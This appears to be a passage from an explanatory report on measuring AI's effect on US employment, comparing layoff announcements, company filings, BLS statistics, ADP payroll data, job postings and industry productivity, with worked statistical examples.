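The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026) warns that companies have incentives to report both too many and too few AI layoffs. A company that credits AI for layoffs sounds efficient, while one that blames weak sales or over-hiring admits to a problem. Companies that sell AI have a further motive to credit it, because their layoffs can serve as advertising. Salesforce, for instance, sells the kind of AI agents that took over its support cases.

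On the other hand, a company that admits to replacing people with AI may alarm its remaining staff, attract political criticism or put off customers. It can avoid disclosing this by leaving vacancies unfilled, which requires no announcement. Klarna shrank mostly in this way. Company announcements also rarely mention contractors who lose work to AI.

Even honest layoff announcements leave out hiring. If a company replaces 200 support workers with AI and hires 150 people to build and sell new products, a count of layoffs records 200 lost jobs, but the company's headcount falls by only 50.

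Finance chiefs have less reason to impress investors or reassure staff when they answer a survey for researchers. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, 44% described roles that AI had replaced or would replace, while 50% said it would replace none. But the expected effect on total employment was below 0.4%. Many companies evidently expect AI to take over some work but don't expect to employ far fewer people.

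#### Optimism, productivity and layoffs

Mark Ma, who studies business at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues tested whether what managers and employees say about AI matches company results. They used millions of employee reviews from the job site Glassdoor, thousands of company financial reports, and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. Ma describes the study in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026).

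Announcements of AI investment and of AI-related job cuts rose together. Ma thinks this shows that companies treat cutting staff as part of their AI strategy, because managers who have spent heavily on AI feel pressure to show a return quickly. Some companies laid people off before investing, to free up money. But both kinds of announcement would also rise together if companies had started attaching the word "AI" to decisions they would have made anyway.

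The stock market's average reaction to the layoff announcements was close to zero, and more than half of the reactions were negative or near zero. This weakens the idea that companies exaggerate AI's role because investors reward it. Managers may still hope for a reward, since shares of a few companies, such as Block, jumped.

Productivity, which the team calculated from company accounts, was strongly linked to employees' opinions of AI but had no measurable link to managers' optimism about it. Ma concludes that layoffs make workers hostile to AI and that this hostility cancels out some of the gains. Productivity could also affect employees' opinions, because staff at a thriving company have less reason to fear for their jobs, while a struggling company is more likely to lay people off and get bad reviews.

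The finding about managers matters for any study that relies on earnings calls. Rice and Guerrini tried to exclude general enthusiasm about AI by counting only statements that a company was already using or investing in it. When they kept only the statements their language model rated as the clearest evidence, their average estimate of the employment gap grew from 1.4 to 2.7 points, although the number of matched pairs fell by half. This suggests that vague statements were making a real difference between companies that use AI and companies that only talk about it look smaller.

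Surveys of executives disagree too. According to Fortune, an Atlanta Fed study found that about 90% of executives believed AI hadn't yet raised productivity at their companies. The finance chiefs in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues reported an average gain in output per worker of about 2%. A few very high answers can't fully explain the difference. The researchers counted the highest possible answer as 15%, so if only 10% of the finance chiefs had reported a gain, the average could not have exceeded 1.5%. The two surveys probably asked different questions of different people, and an executive's view of AI seems to depend on both.

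Employee reviews offer an outside check on what managers claim. Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions* reports that Ma's team now runs an AI Sentiment Tracker, which combines Glassdoor data with earnings calls and layoff announcements. But reviewers choose to post, so they don't represent the whole workforce, and few of them write about AI. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) describes a separate analysis that found 4,278 reviews discussing AI at S&P 500 companies from January 2024 to June 2026. That is fewer than nine per company on average, too few to check any one company's claims.

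## Whether filings can warn before employment statistics do

A company's accounts can give early warning of job losses only if they are published before the employment figures that record those losses, or if they show something those figures leave out. To compare the timing, suppose the invented company lays off its 200 support workers on 2 March 2026 and gives their work to the AI service. It is a large company whose financial year ends in December.

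### One job cut on two calendars

The official dates in the table come from the BLS (2026) release calendar and news releases. The filing dates are the legal deadlines, though many companies file earlier.

| Date | What comes out | What it shows of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2026 | Jobs report for March | part of the national and industry totals |
| 5 May 2026 | Job openings and layoffs for March | part of 1.9 million layoffs that month |
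| 11 May 2026 | 10-Q for January to March | severance, and one month of lower pay |
| 10 August 2026 | 10-Q for April to June | the first full quarter of savings |
| 28 August 2026 | Quarterly census of employment for January to March | part of the totals by county and industry |
| February 2027 | Final revision of the March jobs figure | the jobs total, checked against tax records |
| 1 March 2027 | 10-K for 2026 | a headcount of 3,800 |

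The jobs report comes out a month after the layoffs, while the headcount in the company's 10-K comes out almost a year after them. By then BLS should have finished correcting the March jobs figure. It would also have published its breakdown of jobs gained at growing workplaces and lost at shrinking ones, which takes about seven months.

The first 10-Q comes out much sooner, but its SG&A ratio rises from 25.0% to 27.7% instead of falling, because the January to March quarter includes all $8m of severance and only one month of savings. The ratio falls to 23.6% in the next quarter's accounts, which are due four months after the jobs report. If the SEC adopts its half-yearly option, a company that switched to it would file no accounts covering the cut until August.

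Employment statistics also come out first for companies with other financial years. A company whose year ends on 31 March has to file its 10-K by 1 June, which is about as early as a headcount can reflect the March cut. If the year ends in February, the first headcount to reflect the cut comes out in April 2027, nearly 14 months later.

The jobs report also lags layoffs slightly. BLS counts people on the payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, so layoffs on 20 March would first affect the April report, published on 8 May. Staff still being paid during a notice period count as employed in both the jobs report and the company's headcount.

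Some documents come out before the jobs report. A US company that commits to layoffs involving a material charge generally has to file a Form 8-K, a notice of important events, within four business days. Federal law also requires many larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. Neither document contains any of the three ratios or covers vacancies that a company leaves unfilled.

### Which companies, and why

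BLS surveys about 119,000 businesses and government agencies for the jobs report, according to American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026), but publishes only totals. Filings identify the company, so they may be better at showing where AI replaces workers first.

If AI took over support work at 50 listed companies this year and at thousands of other employers two years later, the accounts of the first 50 could reveal the change while national employment figures still looked normal. This would work as an early warning only if the later employers followed the early ones and analysts could distinguish AI from other causes of a rising ratio.

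Managers' statements might help with the second problem. On earnings calls in the first quarter of 2026, a quarter of S&P 500 companies mentioned at least one measurable effect of AI, up from 13% a year earlier, according to a Morgan Stanley analysis in Axios' *Corporate AI adoption is getting real* (2026).

Most of these statements, however, are about the future. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* used a language model to sort about 911,000 sentences about productivity from earnings calls. Roughly 95% of the sentences that involved AI were about the future, compared with 74% of the others, according to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*. Forecasts can help an analyst choose which companies to watch, but they can't confirm that AI has already replaced workers there.

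### The smallest effect a panel can detect

Averaging over many companies reduces the effect of noise in any one company's accounts. The standard errors Rice and Guerrini report for their 1,296 matched pairs indicate how small an effect such an average can detect.

An estimate is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that size, the estimate would not be significant about half the time. For a study to detect an effect 80% of the time, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. The table applies this rule to the period since late 2022, in percentage points of yearly growth. The last column shows how often a study of this size would detect the effect if the true effect equaled the estimate.

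| | Standard error | Smallest effect detected four times in five | Estimate | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.8 | −0.69 | 63% |
| Revenue per employee | 0.87 | 2.4 | +1.59 | 45% |

Headcount alone is a more sensitive measure than revenue per employee because revenue varies so much for other reasons. More often than not, a study like Rice and Guerrini's would fail to detect an effect on revenue per employee as large as the one they estimated.

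Detecting smaller effects requires far more companies. Finance chiefs' answers implied that AI raised revenue per employee by 0.6% in 2025. Detecting a gain of that size four times in five requires a standard error of about 0.21 percentage points. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of companies, that would take about 21,000 matched adopters. Rice and Guerrini's dataset has only 13,331 companies in total. Detecting the 1.8% gain the same executives forecast for 2026 would take about 2,400 matched adopters. The dataset has 2,756 adopters, so this would be possible if nearly all of them had a good match.

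The effect on jobs may also be smaller than Rice and Guerrini's estimate. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues' *Firm Data on AI* (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives, who expected AI to cut employment at their companies by 0.7% over three years. That is about 0.2 percentage points a year, roughly a quarter of the smallest employment effect this panel would reliably detect.

### From a slowdown to a number of jobs

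Converting Rice and Guerrini's employment estimate into US jobs requires several assumptions:

- The United States has about 160 million payroll jobs.
- Listed companies provide a third of them. This is a guess, because companies' worldwide headcounts don't give a reliable US total.
- Adopters employ 43% of the people who work for listed companies in the US. That is the share of US listed companies that had described sustained AI use by the end of 2025.
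- Hiring slows by the same 0.69 points at adopters' US operations, and no other employer hires more as a result.

The estimate is then 160 million × 1/3 × 43% × 0.69%, or about 158,000 fewer jobs a year, which is 13,000 a month. Adopters are larger than other companies, so they probably employ more than 43% of the workers. If they employ 70%, the figure is 258,000 a year. The margin of error in the 0.69 points alone means the first estimate could be from about 23,000 to 293,000 a year.

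The last assumption could make the total too high or too low. People whom adopters don't hire may find work elsewhere, which would reduce the loss. If adopters also take customers from rivals, as firms that adopted robots did in France, the loss would be larger.

Employers added an average of 67,000 jobs a month in the year before November 2026, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). A loss of 13,000 a month would be sizeable compared with that, but the first published figures are too imprecise to show it. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that BLS lowered its September and October figures by a total of 78,000 jobs, or an average of 39,000 a month.

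BLS also corrects its March job count each year, using unemployment insurance tax records that cover about 97% of jobs. Over the past ten years, these corrections have averaged 0.2% of employment in either direction, according to BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026). That is about 320,000 jobs, twice the estimated yearly effect of AI at firms that adopt it.

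| March figure | Yearly revision |
|---|---|
| 2024 | −598,000 |
| 2025 | −862,000 |
| 2026, preliminary | −79,000 |

The 2024 figure is from Sheehan's *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000* (2026) and the 2025 figure is from BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). If the slowdown continued at the same pace, it would take two years to equal an average revision. Even then, the jobs total wouldn't show that AI was the cause. Company-level data could therefore reveal something the national total misses, but only as an average over more than a thousand adopters.

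### Why one company's ratio mostly gives false alarms

The spread between Rice and Guerrini's pairs is around 30 points, so a single company's growth in revenue per employee typically differs from its peers' average by about 20 points.

Suppose 100 companies out of 1,000 replace 5% of their staff with AI, which raises their revenue per employee by about 5%. An analyst flags any company whose revenue per employee grew at least 20 percentage points more than its peers'. If the deviations follow a bell curve, about 16% of the other 900 companies are flagged by chance. The table also shows a stricter threshold, and a case in which the 100 companies replace 20% of their staff, which raises their revenue per employee by 25%.

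| Staff replaced at the 100 companies | Threshold | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 points | 23 | 143 | 14% |
| 5% | 40 points | 4 | 20 | 16% |
| 20% | 20 points | 60 | 143 | 30% |
| 20% | 40 points | 23 | 20 | 53% |

In the first case, a flagged company is hardly more likely to have replaced workers than one picked at random, since 10% of all companies did so. Doubling the threshold removes most false alarms, but also most of the correct flags. Even when the companies that replace workers replace a fifth of their staff, the analyst has to choose between a lower threshold that finds 60 of them along with 143 false alarms and a higher one that finds only 23. Results from real accounts would probably be worse, because mergers and sales of businesses cause more extreme changes than a bell curve allows for.

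Flagging only companies with falling headcount would still produce many false alarms. De Lima, Johnston and Malin (2026) report in *The AI and labor landscape 2026* that 994 companies in the S&P Global 1200, an index of large companies worldwide, had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. If AI had replaced workers at 120 of them, 88% of the flags would be false. The count of 994 is surprisingly high, given that Revelio Labs found that worldwide employment at S&P 500 companies had risen slightly since 2023. But if only 300 companies had shrunk, including the same 120, 60% of the flags would still be false.

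### An indicator that someone could test

A better indicator would compare groups of companies and use the pay figures that US companies will soon have to publish.

An analyst could group companies by their exposure to AI. An occupation is *exposed* if AI can do, or already does, much of its work. The analyst could use job titles in online profiles to estimate what share of each company's 2022 staff worked in exposed occupations, which avoids relying on what managers say about AI. Using 2022 staff matters because a company that has since replaced its support staff would otherwise look unexposed. The analyst would then pair each highly exposed company with a less exposed one of similar size, growth and industry.

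The number of pairs limits what the comparison can detect. If individual companies typically deviate by 20 points, a comparison of 400 pairs can reliably detect a gap of 4 points in yearly growth, and one of 1,600 pairs a gap of 2. The S&P 500 has too few companies to supply that many pairs. Companies in the same industry also tend to employ similar kinds of staff, so many pairs would differ little in exposure to AI.

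Unlike revenue per employee, value added per employee removes the effect of reselling and partly corrects for outsourcing. When the invented company replaces 200 people, revenue per employee rises 5.3% whether the work goes to AI or to a contractor. Value added per employee rises from $162,500 to $169,500 (4.3%) with the $6m AI service and to $167,400 (3.0%) with the $14m contractor. Because the measure rises in both cases, it needs a further check.

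**Purchased services.** The indicator could ignore a fall in pay when the company's other costs rise by at least half as much. At the invented company, this rule correctly counts the AI service, where other costs rise by 30% of the fall in pay, and correctly ignores the domestic contractor (70%), but it wrongly counts the foreign supplier (45%). The 50% limit is arbitrary, and a large AI bill would exceed it, so analysts would need to set the limit from real cases.

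An analyst who chooses the alarm threshold after seeing the figures can always find one that triggers the alarm. Publishing the threshold beforehand prevents this, but even a fixed threshold gives false alarms if analysts apply it often enough. If the tests are independent and each has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 22% over ten yearly tests and 64% over 40 quarterly tests.

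An analyst could test the indicator on past episodes. The office software of the 1990s could show whether it gives a warning when software replaces office workers. The recovery after the 2008 financial crisis and the technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023 could show whether it avoids false warnings when something else changes the accounts. For each episode, the analyst would use the accounts as first published, without later corrections, and record how many months before or after the employment figures any warning came.

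Most US companies have no published pay totals for those years. A trial could instead use American banks and companies that follow international accounting rules, since both report pay totals. It would also have few episodes to test. Even if the indicator gave no warning in any of five episodes without substitution, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%. The trial could more easily rule out a bad indicator than establish a good one.

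The full version would have to wait for the new pay figures, in many cases until early 2029.

### Faster evidence

Other data already offer some of what an analyst would want from filings, and they cover 2026.

#### Payroll records

ADP handles payroll for roughly one in six American workers (Fortune, 2026). *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used its monthly records for individual workers and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to others, after controlling for changes that affected each employer as a whole. Employment of experienced workers remained stable.

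The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP now update the main results every month in the *Canaries Dashboard*. Figures for April 2026 were public by late June. The jobs report comes out faster, but ADP's records show employment by age within detailed occupations, which neither the jobs report nor a 10-K does.

In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen extended the data to June in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with a 15% gap a year earlier. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks. The researchers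 saw no widespread job losses from AI across the economy.

A change like this would barely show in a company's accounts. Suppose 100 of the invented company's 4,000 employees are young people in exposed jobs. If it employed 19 fewer of them and its revenue stayed the same, revenue per employee would rise by only 0.5%.

Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) replied in detail to the original finding. Fortune reports that Google economists blamed interest rates, while others blamed over-hiring in technology. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) answered in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI.

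They acknowledged, however, that once they allowed for each employer's overall changes in employment, the decline became significant only in 2024, so other causes explain at least part of the earlier drop. In their August revision, they add that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that some of the difference in trends began before generative AI was widely used. Estimates that allow for employers' overall hiring have also become more sensitive to the exact method.

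The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the government's monthly household survey up to September 2026. In its estimates, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 0% to 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 7% to 8% in other occupations. The gap is therefore about 3% to 8%, less than half of ADP's 19%, and the margins of error are wide.

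Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the same survey to look at unemployment in June, July and August 2026. The rate for recent graduates didn't jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate didn't increase significantly in 2026 either.

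These results can all be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a less exposed occupation, which would lower employment in programming without raising unemployment.

#### Job postings

If companies replace workers by leaving vacancies unfilled, their job postings should fall before their headcount does. Revelio Labs published its March figures in *Job Openings* (2026) on 2 April, a day before the jobs report and a month before the official count of openings. Postings were down 0.6% from February and 5.8% from a year earlier.

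Job postings are only a rough stand-in for official openings. Revelio Labs counted about 17.5 million postings, while BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) reported 6.9 million openings. LinkUp (2026), another company that tracks postings, forecast 6.84 million official openings for March, which was close to the published figure, but simply repeating February's 6.88 million would probably have been closer.

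BLS revises up to five years of its official employment count annually. Job postings can fall for many reasons besides AI, as they did when interest rates rose in 2022. But they list the employer and the job, so an analyst could check whether a company had stopped advertising for support staff but not for salespeople.

#### AI use and spending

Payment data such as Ramp's can show the month a company starts buying AI, often well before its next 10-K. But heavy AI spenders in Ramp's data went on to hire more people, so rising AI spending isn't by itself a warning that AI is replacing labor.

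In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to do. They found no detectable effect on employment in the occupations where people used AI most, but real wage growth in those occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023 relative to others.

Edlich and Slok's finding is nearly the reverse of the pattern in ADP's records, where employment changed and base pay mostly didn't. They look at whole occupations, so stable numbers of experienced workers could hide a decline in junior ones. The disagreement matters for choosing a ratio because, if AI mainly holds down pay, the labor cost share would fall while revenue per employee stayed the same.

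#### Industry productivity

Analysts can combine official output and payroll figures to calculate output per worker by industry every quarter. According to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026), Eric Basmajian of EPB Research found that output per worker in information, professional services and finance had grown about 5% a year since the end of 2022, compared with 2.2% a year from 2005 to 2022. In the rest of the private economy, growth rose only from 0.9% to 1.4%.

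The information sector changed most. From late 2022 to mid-2026, its output rose 35% while its payroll employment fell 10%, so output per job rose by half. About three-quarters of that gain came from higher output and a quarter from fewer jobs. Output per job ended 19% above its earlier trend, which implies that the trend alone would have raised it by almost 7% a year. The sector also sells AI, which makes these figures harder to interpret, as it does Slok's chart.

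A *Financial Times* analysis cited in the same article found that the productivity gain barely appeared in the United Kingdom, Canada or continental Europe, and that the US acceleration began in 2022, before today's AI agents. Goldman Sachs found weaker job growth and higher unemployment in the non-manufacturing industries that rely more on AI. But it estimated that employment in the most exposed industries was only about 10,000 jobs below its long-run trend over three months.

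Company announcements suggest a bigger effect, but it is still small compared with normal turnover. From January to September 2026, employers blamed AI for 120,136 announced job cuts, equal to about 6% of layoffs and dismissals in March alone.

Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, notes that companies have historically tended to automate and cut staff around downturns. If AI follows that pattern, most of the substitution will happen when falling sales push revenue per employee down and the SG&A ratio up, which would hide its effect on both ratios.
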